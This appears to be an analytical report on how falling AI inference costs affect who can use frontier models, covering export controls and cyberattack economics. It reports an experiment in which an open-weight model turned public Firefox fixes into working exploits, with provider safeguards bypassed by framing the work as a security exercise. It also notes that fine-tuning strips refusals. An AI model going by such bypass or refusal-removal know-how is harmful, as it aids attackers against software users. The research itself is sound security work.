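| None | 40 | 60 | 80 | $1,000 |
| 10-fold | 50 | 70 | 90 | $100 |
| 100-fold | 60 | 80 | 100 | $10 |
| 1,000-fold | 70 | 90 | 110 | $1 |

The last column shows the access effect. At first only the leader can do the dangerous job, and by the end everyone can. The other columns show the performance effect, with the leader staying 40 points ahead of the individual throughout.

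The lead does shrink if performance has a ceiling. Computers could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and after that, spending more improved accuracy by almost nothing. If no one could score above 90 in the example, the leader's advantage over the individual would fall from 40 points to 20 by the last row. But in a contest, even a tiny lead can be worth a great deal. Pilz and colleagues mention stock trading, where a slightly faster trader can take the whole profit, and lawsuits, where only one side wins.

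They assume that each actor's budget stays constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and that people can use only models they trained themselves. They know the first assumption is unrealistic, since leaders have raised their spending much faster than others. In the example, if costs fall tenfold and the leader also spends ten times more, the leader gains 20 points and the individual gains 10.

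Equal gains are even less likely in inference than in training, because filling batches takes many customers and buying the newest racks takes a lot of capital. If a large operator's costs fall tenfold, and a factor of three comes from fuller batches and newer racks, the costs of someone running a model alone fall only 3.3-fold, which adds 5 points instead of 10. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports a similar pattern in training experiments on small models. Some improvements were worth up to 3.5 times the computing power at every size tested, while others made the smallest models worse, a loss that disappeared only as the models grew.

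The third assumption doesn't apply to inference. A person who buys answers from a provider or downloads an open-weight model benefits from someone else's training run for the price of running the model. Cheap inference therefore narrows the gap more than cheap training does, but only for models that developers choose to sell or publish.

### The "meek models" argument

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson begin with a scaling law, an equation fitted to many training runs. It predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly the model guesses the next token of a text:

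loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × *C*^(−0.155)

*C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The 1.7 is a floor, because human writing is partly unpredictable. Each hundredfold increase in *C* roughly halves the second term.

They then compare two developers. The "meek" one always spends $1,000, enough for about 10^20 operations at the start. The other starts with the same budget and multiplies it by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and from training methods that improve 2.8-fold. Putting these figures into the equation gives:

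| Year | Leader's spending | Reducible loss, $1,000 model | Reducible loss, leader's model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then closes, even though the leader is spending 340,000 times as much by year 10. Under an older scaling law, the gap peaks after about ten years.

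For people who only want to run models, the gap closes much faster. Gundlach and colleagues give this user a fixed budget per token. Since the cost of a token depends mainly on the number of parameters, a tenfold cut in cost lets the same money run a model ten times larger. A larger model also needs more text to train well, about 20 tokens for each parameter, and training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token:

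7 billion parameters × 140 billion tokens × 6 = 5.9 × 10^21 operations

70 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens × 6 = 5.9 × 10^23 operations

Training a model with ten times as many parameters on ten times as much text takes a hundred times the compute. This halves the reducible loss, and the user pays for none of the training.

To estimate how fast users catch up with leaders, the paper uses the slowest price fall in Epoch's 2025 study, 9-fold a year. At that rate, the model a user can afford improves each year as if its training compute had grown 9² × 2.8, or about 227 times. The leaders' models improve as if theirs had grown 5 × 2.8, or 14 times. A user whose affordable model starts a million times behind would catch up in about five years. After that, further price cuts wouldn't get the user a better model, because they could already rent the best one available. The paper acknowledges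 that this calculation counts some training progress twice, because the 9-fold figure already includes part of it.

The same formula shows how much of this depends on serving systems. Better training methods help both sides equally, so the user narrows the gap only if the square of the yearly cost reduction exceeds 5, the yearly growth in the leaders' training compute. That requires costs to fall more than 2.2-fold a year. If serving software accounts for a third of the 5.3-fold yearly fall on science questions, it lowers costs only about 1.7-fold a year. That is too slow by itself, but chips improving 1.4-fold a year bring the total to 2.4-fold, which is just enough. If leaders' training compute now grows more slowly, as Ord believes, a slower fall in costs would be enough.

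Gundlach and colleagues also looked for convergence in real scores. They compared the best model priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best model at any price on MMLU-Pro, up to May 2025. The gap had shrunk quickly. However, no model can score above 100% on such a test, so others are bound to catch up once leaders come close to the top. When the researchers compared models of a fixed size instead of a fixed price, the data were inconclusive, and the gap may even have been growing.

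They have their own doubts about the theory. The scaling law describes how well a model imitates human text, but developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded for success. A model can learn skills this way that rarely appear in human text, and nobody knows whether the same diminishing returns apply. A small difference in loss can also accompany a large difference in ability. For example, very few tokens on the internet depend on arithmetic, so being unable to add raises a model's average loss only slightly.

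Their other doubt is that a small lead can decide the outcome when there is an opponent. A runner who is 1% faster wins nearly every race. Similarly, a developer with ever more computing power might keep finding situations that are new to its rivals' models. They add that this advantage could also fade once both sides play almost perfectly.

Long jobs preserve a lead for a similar reason. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 95%, they look nearly equal on single questions, but on a job where 100 steps must all be right, the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 0.6%. This seems a more serious problem for the theory than it was in early 2025, because agents now do so much of the work.

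### Buying better answers with more inference

A user can also spend more on a model without switching to a larger one, by letting it reason for longer or try several times. Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing this with pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

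Since an order of magnitude is a factor of ten, ten times the inference is equivalent to about five times (10^0.7) the pre-training. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a later, more cautious range of 3 to 10 times.

A tenfold cut in the price of inference lets a user buy ten times as much, which by this rule is worth about a fivefold increase in pre-training compute. That is far below the hundredfold gain in the "meek models" calculation, where the user moves up to a larger model that someone has already trained, whereas Ord's user runs the same model for longer. People who already use the best model they can get can only run it for longer, so price cuts help them much less than they help people who have had to settle for a small model.

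The gains from extra inference often level off after a few orders of magnitude, so cheaper inference can narrow the gap between rich and poor users. Suppose one person spends $1 on a question and another spends $1,000, and the model stops improving beyond $10,000 of inference at today's prices. The second person gets 1,000 times as much inference, which is worth about 126 times the pre-training. If costs fall a thousandfold, the first person's $1 buys what costs $1,000 today. The second person's $1,000 buys what costs $1 million today, but only the first $10,000 of that helps. The second person's advantage shrinks to 10 times as much useful inference, worth about five times the pre-training.

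Developers keep increasing the amount of inference a model can use before the gains level off. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much computing as the company's smallest reasoning model. The limit also depends on the task. Extra inference helps most when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, or when the task would take a person a long time.

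### Which of Ord's conclusions cheaper serving reverses

Ord worked out what would follow if developers improved their models mainly by using more inference per answer. Cheaper serving undoes several of these consequences but leaves one standing and makes another worse:

| If the best answers need more inference | If serving gets cheaper |
|---|---|
| The same chips can run fewer copies of a model at once | Reversed, if the saving comes from more tokens per chip |
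| The first human-level systems may cost more than human workers | Reversed: they undercut human wages sooner |
| Stolen weights are worth less, because the thief must still pay for inference | Reversed |
| Open-weight models matter less, for good and for harm | Reversed |
| Each extra customer costs more to serve, which may leave room for smaller firms | Reversed |
| Richer users get better answers | Not reversed, except where the gains level off |
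| Limits on training compute miss more of the capable systems | Made worse |

Inference per task and tokens per chip have been rising together, so the net effect on how many copies of a model a developer can run depends on which has risen more. If a developer uses 100 times as much inference per task, its chips can run only 1% as many copies. A tenfold gain in tokens per chip raises that to 10% of the original number.

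In his later version, Ord adds an exception to his point about stolen and open-weight models. High running costs matter to a thief who wants to serve millions of customers, but much less to someone who needs a few very good answers, for example about acquiring chemical or biological weapons. That person can spend thousands of times the usual amount on a single question, so more models become good enough for the purpose.

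Cheaper inference adds to this danger, though perhaps not by much. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, one that uses 10,000 times the inference costs $100, and a tenfold price cut brings that down to $10. A group planning an attack could pay either sum. The price matters less than whether the model's answers keep improving with that much inference.

#### Thresholds for training compute

California's AI safety law has a threshold like the EU's, but at 10^26 training operations instead of 10^25. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. With 10,000 times the inference, it might perform like a model trained with almost 10^27 operations, which would be above both. Each fall in inference costs makes using that much inference more affordable.

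Training compute has become an unreliable guide to capability for other reasons too. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about a quarter as many as the original GPT-4 and fewer than the EU's limit. It scores slightly higher on Epoch's general index of capability than xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025, which may have taken 86 times as many operations to train. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and better training methods presumably explain much of the difference. But a regulator who looked only at training compute would have examined Grok 4 and not Kimi K2.5.

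*Small models, big threats* (2026) raises the same problem for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Quantization and other efficiency techniques increasingly let people run these models on cheap hardware, and the harmful campaigns the paper studied needed only modest computing power.

Ord would still keep the thresholds, because the most capable models will probably keep using the most training compute and can also benefit from extra inference. He suggests testing models with large inference budgets, or adding a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length. Regulators could also base thresholds on a model's capabilities instead of its training compute. The EU's code of practice already tells developers to take inference into account, and the EU's AI Act allows officials to designate a model as risky because of its capabilities.

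#### Inference as a way to train

Leaders can also use cheap inference to build better models. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, shows how:

1. A network suggests promising moves, and a search program calls it thousands of times to look ahead.
2. The search finds better moves than the network suggests by itself, but it takes much more computing.
3. Training teaches the network to predict the search's choices directly.
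4. The improved network then guides a new search, and the cycle repeats.

The final network reached a rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a professional player, and 5,185 with search, far above any human.

Language models might improve in the same way, by learning to immediately give answers that previously took them long reasoning to find. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen a laboratory do this successfully, and he thought the process might stall early. If it works, cheaper inference would most help the companies with the most chips and the best starting models, so the gap could widen. Outsiders might not notice until a company released the result.

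### The gap in 2026

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and Epoch AI intends a 10-point difference to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI uses the index to estimate how many months the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does the same with an index from Artificial Analysis. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a test in which models check photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

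| Source | Skill | Period | Open-weight models behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months (7 points) |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months (8 points) |
| AISI | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 3 months |

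These figures show no clear trend. AISI's gap was 6 to 10 months in its earlier internal tests and had since narrowed, while Epoch's general gap grew slightly. Raschka also measured how far individual models lagged on the day of their release. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Between releases the lag grows by a day every day, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

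The true gap is probably larger than the general indices suggest. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up when the closed model is no longer significantly better, and a stricter rule would raise its estimate of the lag from 4 months to 6. Developers of open-weight models also seem to tune them more heavily for public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The leading companies also have stronger models that they haven't released.

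The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index in August 2025, and its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 the following April, a rise of about 13 points a year. Bogaart and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November, a rise of about 27 points a year. A model six months behind would trail by about 7 points at the earlier rate and about 13 at the later one. One unusually strong release accounts for part of the acceleration, so the faster rate may not last.

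Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one fixed set of benchmarks to measure the gap over several years, because each benchmark suits the models of its own time. On an old test, every developer's models eventually score near the top, and the gap seems to vanish. Evidence for convergence from MMLU-Pro has the same weakness.

The lag of open-weight models says little about serving costs in particular. It would exist even if inference were free, because it depends on who can train a strong model and who decides to publish one. Comparing the cheap and expensive models of a single company comes closer to testing the "meek models" argument. Epoch AI's scores allow this for two companies:

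| Company and generation | Main model | Cheaper model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 (June 2025) | Pro, 146.7 | Flash, 140.4 | 6.3 |
| Google, Gemini 3 (late 2025) | Pro, 153.5 | Flash, 150.9 | 2.5 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-5, 150.0 | Mini, 145.6 | 4.4 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | GPT-5.4, 156.1 | Mini, 148.7 | 7.4 |

Google's gap shrank and OpenAI's grew. This is a rough test, because the scores have margins of error of several points and a "mini" model doesn't cost the same in every generation. Still, if the general convergence that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson saw in early 2025 had continued, both companies' gaps should have shrunk.

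Open weights don't guarantee a low price either. Tunguz (2026), an investor, calculated in July that the median leading open-weight model cost only about 15% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, although the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less.

So far the evidence fits Pilz, Heim and Brown better than the "meek models" argument. Others reach each new level of ability within months, but by then the leaders have moved ahead. For someone who needs only a fixed level, the wait is short and the price falls in the meantime. Roodman and Emberson found that prices initially fall 66% a quarter. At that rate, the price would be about a quarter of its starting level after a four-month lag and about a twelfth after seven months, at least for customers of commercial providers.

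## What it takes to run a frontier-scale model

Anyone who wants to use a strong model can buy access from its developer, buy access to an open-weight model from a hosting company, or run an open-weight model privately. The choice affects the price, and it also decides who can refuse a request:

| | Developer | Hosting company | Private machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Price per token, with no fixed cost | Price per token, often the same as the developer's | About $16 an hour for eight H100s, busy or idle |
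| Skill | Opening an account, or writing a few lines of code | The same | Installing and maintaining serving software, and linking dozens of chips for the largest models |
| Safeguards | Trained refusals, filters, account checks and bans | Trained refusals, plus whatever checks the host applies | Trained refusals, until the operator removes them |

Private machines can be bought or rented. A company that rents out chips knows who is paying, but it normally doesn't see what they ask the model.

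### What access costs

Open-weight models usually cost less than the best closed ones, though sometimes only a little less. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives scores and costs per task from Artificial Analysis's index for the models of August 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34 a task, and xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 61 at $0.84. Two Chinese open-weight models tied at 60, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at $0.84 a task and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at $0.68. GLM-5.3 therefore cost 71% less than Opus 5 but only 19% less than Grok 4.6.

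Hosts mostly charge what the developer charges:

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Developer's price per million tokens, input / output | Other hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $3.00 / $15.00 | $2.50 / $14.00 to $3.00 / $15.00 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | $1.40 / $4.40 | $1.40 / $4.40 |

Morph lists Kimi K3 at slightly less than Moonshot's price, and Doubleword's *Kimi K3* lists it at the same price as Moonshot. On the day Moonshot published the weights, seven providers already offered the model on the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's price (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

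The licence may be one reason. Under a clause Willison quotes, a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. This gives Moonshot some control over its largest competitors. But SiliconFlow's *GLM-5.3* and Doubleword's *GLM 5.3* list Z.ai's exact input and output prices too, so the licence is probably not the whole explanation. Hosts may also see no need to undercut the price of a popular new model.

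Prices vary more for an older model. Token Monopoly's *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers* compares 22 hosts of Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's trillion-parameter model from April 2026. For 150 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens a month, they charge between $204 and $315, and Moonshot charges $263. Doubleword halves its GLM-5.3 price for buyers who can wait up to 24 hours, presumably because it can use their jobs to fill its batches in quiet periods.

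Open weights also protect customers when a developer retires a model. Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* announces that the company will retire its whole K2 series by the end of December 2026, but other hosts have the weights and can keep serving the models.

But the newest open-weight models don't always undercut closed ones. Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026) lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October, at $2 for input and $10 for output, the same prices as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5.

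Hosts control their customers less tightly than developers do. The developer's filters and account checks stay on the developer's machines, so each host decides which safeguards to add. Hosts can still make misuse harder by limiting what they offer. SiliconFlow, for example, doesn't support further training of GLM-5.3, and such training is the usual way to remove a model's refusals.

### Fitting a trillion parameters into memory

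Someone who wants to avoid hosts as well has to find enough memory. A model's parameters take up

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

For a trillion-parameter model, this gives:

| Bits per parameter | Memory | 24 GB consumer cards needed | Servers of eight 80 GB chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 84 | 4 |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 42 | 2 |
| 4 | 500 GB | 21 | 1 |

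These are minimums, because the key-value cache needs space too. At 4 bits, one server has 140 GB left for it. Twenty-one gaming cards would be a poor substitute for that server even though they have enough memory, because they would exchange results over much slower connections for every token.

Kimi K3 is larger still, with a download of 1.56 TB even though Moonshot stores most of the parameters at 4 bits. Holding it in memory takes at least three eight-chip servers, or 65 consumer cards. Moonshot recommends 64 or more linked chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 64 chips costs $128 an hour, or about $93,000 a month. A medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could pay this, but few individuals could.

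### Why running a model alone costs more

Renting one server for Kimi K2.6 costs $16 an hour, or $11,680 for a month of continuous use. A customer with the monthly workload above would pay a host $204 to $315, so a private server that stays on all month costs 37 to 57 times as much.

The operator can save money by renting the server only while it has work to do. The bill then depends on how many requests run in the same batch. With invented but plausible speeds for a mixture-of-experts model, writing the month's 30 million output tokens would cost:

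| Requests at once | Tokens per second for each | Hours of rent | Total rent | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 83 | $1,333 | $44.44 |
| 10 | 60 | 14 | $222 | $7.41 |
| 100 | 30 | 2.8 | $44 | $1.48 |

Reading the 150 million input tokens would add about an hour in each case. Someone who sends one request at a time pays four to six times what a host would charge, even without paying for idle hours. A large host has hundreds of requests waiting at any moment and can spread the model over more chips, so its own costs are probably below those in the last row.

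The table also shows a weakness in the argument that private users miss out on batching. A batch is made up of simultaneous requests, and one person can generate plenty of them. Someone chatting with a private model gets none of the benefit of batching, but requests from 100 agents searching for flaws in different programs can be batched, provided that the server has room for all their caches. The disadvantage of private use is therefore smallest for the kinds of misuse that need the most inference.

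Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises businesses, forecasts that running a trillion-parameter model will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. A 90% fall over five years is about 37% a year, much slower than the threshold estimates, presumably mainly because Gartner holds model size fixed and so leaves out the gain from replacing a large model with a small one. Gartner also expects costs to be considerably higher on a mix of older chips than on the newest ones, and expects providers to keep part of the saving. It estimates that an agent needs 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot. If tokens become ten times cheaper, an agent's task in 2030 would cost providers 0.5 to 3 times as much as a chatbot's in 2025.

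### Methods that help small operators

Quantization matters most to people who are short of memory, because it may let them run a model that didn't fit before. GLM-5.3 takes up 753 GB at 8 bits, too much for an eight-chip server. Quantizing it to 4 bits cuts that to about 377 GB, which leaves 263 GB for the cache. Kimi K3's developer has already quantized it to 4 bits, and going lower would probably reduce its quality.

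A patient user could run a mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K2.6 without any AI chips. A server can hold 768 GB of ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than the fast memory on AI chips. If the server reads that memory at 400 GB a second, a conventional trillion-parameter model at 4 bits would produce less than one token a second. Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion parameters, or 16 GB, for each token, so it could produce at most 25 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. Long prompts would still be slow, because ordinary processors lack the arithmetic speed needed for prefill.

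Using a smaller model reduces the hardware needed the most. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters takes 16 GB of memory, so it fits on a 24 GB graphics card with room for a cache. In January 2025, a distilled DeepSeek model with about 33 billion parameters scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, the same score that OpenAI's closed model o1-mini had reached four months earlier.

Some models fall between these sizes. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters and uses 18 billion per token. According to the reseller APIYI, it costs $0.15 for input and $0.50 for output, about a ninth of the price of GLM-5.3. It scored 84.3 on a test of command-line work, just behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 85.0. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 160 GB, so it needs seven consumer cards or three H100s.

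Serving engineers have put much of their recent effort into methods like continuous batching, running prefill and decoding on separate machines, and using racks of 72 linked chips. These methods help much less when someone has only one card and one request.

### How long a gaming card takes to catch up

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming card could match the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. Qwen3 30B, a small model from Alibaba, for example, scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2025, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 eight months earlier.

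Epoch AI warns that the real delay may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. Small models that catch up with an old model are still far behind the current ones. The best small model in Epoch's data scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, about level with o1, but xAI's Grok 4 scored 87% the same month.

Epoch's data end in August 2025, before long agent jobs became the main test of a strong model. Those jobs are harder to run on a single card because their caches also take up memory. A talk by Ahmad Osman, published by AI Engineer (2026), suggests a longer wait. He predicted that a 32 GB RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, around late 2027, and called this conservative. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was already several points behind the best models of summer 2026, so on this forecast a card would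 trail the frontier by more than 18 months. His forecast is one person's guess and weak evidence against Epoch's measured trend, but Epoch's data are over a year old.

Apart from quantization, which gets a larger model onto the card, better serving does little to shorten this delay.

### Models that some buyers cannot get

Price doesn't determine who can use a model that its developer keeps private or sells only to approved customers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of breaking into software. Z.ai sold access to GLM-5.3 immediately but planned to withhold the weights for about two weeks while selected security firms tested the model.

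In the summer of 2026, registration kept models that were clearly better at attacking software out of general reach. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5 at finding flaws in source code (84.5% against 83.8%), but much worse at turning flaws into working attacks on well-defended software (54.4% against 78.0%). American and British government institutes found a larger gap when they tested Kimi K3 in July. On a set of 41 such tasks, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, the most serious kind of attack. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks.

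The difference didn't last long. By November, Bogaart and colleagues had reported that GLM-5.3 carried out a type of attack on web browsers that used to require considerable expertise or special access to a leading model. A registration scheme can delay general access to an ability until an open-weight model acquires it, and the cost of inference begins to matter only after that.

### Where the chips are

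Epoch estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%.

Ownership is just as concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, even as the price of using models fell sharply over the same period.

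China's share is small partly because the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022. Smugglers have made up some of the difference. Epoch estimates that they brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s through 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China's own chip industry is far behind, and Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026.

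Beijing restricts imports as well. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licences allowed large Chinese companies up to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, but most had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter of 2026 and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

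### What cheaper serving does to export controls

Export controls limit the number of chips, but efficiency gains let each chip do more. If algorithms improve about 3-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, a country with a seventh of America's chips could match America's present output, at the same quality, in a little under two years without importing anything. It would take nearly four years with only the 1.7-fold yearly gain that serving software might provide. American companies get the same gains, so the ratio between the two countries would not change. The controls are therefore better at preserving a lead than at keeping any particular capability out of China.

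A newer rule shows how efficiency weakens a fixed limit. Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could still rent them abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how firms such as Megaspeed built data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. In November 2026 BIS, the American agency in charge of export controls, extended the restrictions to this kind of remote access (BIS, 2026).

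The limit is 12 million points of "total processing performance" per data centre, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary. A supplier needs a licence for chips if it knows that the data centre will provide more than this to companies with headquarters in China. A chip's points are its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

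H100: 1,979 × 8 = about 15,800 points

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips

DeepSeek served all its users in February 2025 with an average of 1,814 chips that were as fast as H100s at arithmetic. If each chip produced 2.4 times as many tokens, the same traffic would fit under the limit.

The points measure only arithmetic, so they miss most of the GB300's advantage in inference. If BIS counted the chip's 8-bit arithmetic, about 300 GB300s would stay under the limit and do the agent work of 7,600 H100s. Fewer would fit under the limit if BIS counted the chip's faster 4-bit arithmetic, but the points would still understate its advantage in inference.

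The rule adds up capacity across data centres that share work as one system. That suits training, which needs many closely linked chips. Inference is easier to divide, because each data centre can run its own copy of a model. A company could presumably rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres, though regulators might still treat them as linked.

Other efficiency gains make the export controls more effective. The largest gains in the InferenceX tests came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the controls are meant to keep from Chinese companies. The H200s that America did license are from the older generation, whose software has little room left to improve. As more of the savings come from new racks, a country without them falls further behind on cost.

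Memory may matter more than arithmetic. Huawei's main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits beside an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much available as Huawei in 2026, falling to 11 times in 2028. Smaller caches, such as DeepSeek's 890-byte cache, and 4-bit parameters reduce the need for this memory, so they help Chinese operators more than American ones. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips have begun to run popular models for users.

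An article from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that China's computing shortage will get worse anyway, because demand is growing faster than supply. It supports keeping the controls, and estimates that three million imported H200s would have given China more computing power than its own factories could supply before 2028 or 2029. If demand does outgrow supply, cheaper serving would ease the shortage but not end it.

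None of this does much to stop a small group. The November rule also removed an American control on exporting model weights. The previous administration had created that control in January 2025, and the next one had declined to enforce it. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese anyway, and anyone can download them. Renting one server for a weekend would cost $768 at the prices assumed here.

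## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A criminal who attacks computers for money can expect a profit when

chance of success × gain > cost of the attempt

If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and a success brings in $500, the average attempt earns 50 cents. Attempts that cost $5 each lose money, while attempts that cost 5 cents each make a profit. At the same odds, each fall in cost brings smaller targets into range:

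| Cost of one attempt | Smallest gain that pays | Possible target |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100,000 | A medium-sized company |
| $5 | $5,000 | A small shop |
| $0.50 | $500 | A household |
| $0.05 | $50 | Almost anyone with a bank card |

Cheaper inference changes little for well-funded attackers, such as government spies and some criminal gangs. A gang with a 10% chance of extorting $1 million from a hospital can expect $100,000 on average. If the attempt costs $100 instead of $1,000, the expected profit rises from $99,000 to $99,900, but the gang would have attacked anyway.

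Price also matters less when inference is a small part of the cost. An attacker may also have to pay for servers, stolen address lists and someone to launder the money. If an attempt costs 10 cents in inference and 50 cents in other expenses, making inference free would only let the attacker in the first example break even.

Some attacks are expensive to prepare but cost almost nothing to repeat. Someone who finds a flaw in a popular program can use it against everyone who runs that program, so the preparation may cost very little per victim.

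### The Firefox experiment

In the autumn of 2026, Epoch AI measured the cost of preparing one such attack. Software makers often publish a security fix days or weeks before users receive it, and the fix can reveal the flaw during this interval, called the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes tests in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours to attack each new version of the Firefox browser. The model worked offline and received only information that was public when that version came out.

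GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. It failed against Google's Chrome, although the researchers spent around $100,000 trying. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might have worked.

The $1,000 does not include preparation. The Firefox research cost over $100,000 in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal would need to do only some of that work. If preparation cost $50,000 and the criminal then attacked ten versions, the average cost would be $6,000 per version.

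Even at $6,000, an attack on Firefox, which has 200 million users, would cost only 60 cents per victim if it reached 10,000 people and less than a cent if it reached a million. Further price cuts would therefore hardly change the economics of attacking Firefox, but they could matter more for obscure software. At $1,000, an attack on a program with 500 users costs at least $2 per victim, and a tenfold fall in price would lower that minimum to 20 cents.

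The attack also became possible for reasons other than price. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos Preview model had largely removed the need for rare expertise in turning a fix into an attack. The model built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes and 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. Anthropic adds that the other steps of a real attack still take resources.

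The researchers also did not have to run GLM-5.3 privately. They bought access from commercial providers, whose safeguards never stopped them, though they had described the task as a security exercise. A real attacker could do the same and get the low prices that come with large batches.

Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall. Their tests did help Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox. The team found and reported an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

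### The HAWK case

Defenders can also gain from inference, even when it is expensive. HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or published a program. It was meant to withstand future quantum computers. It had reached the third round of a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency, when two Anthropic researchers, Straznickas and Weis (2026), published a much faster way to recover its secret keys.

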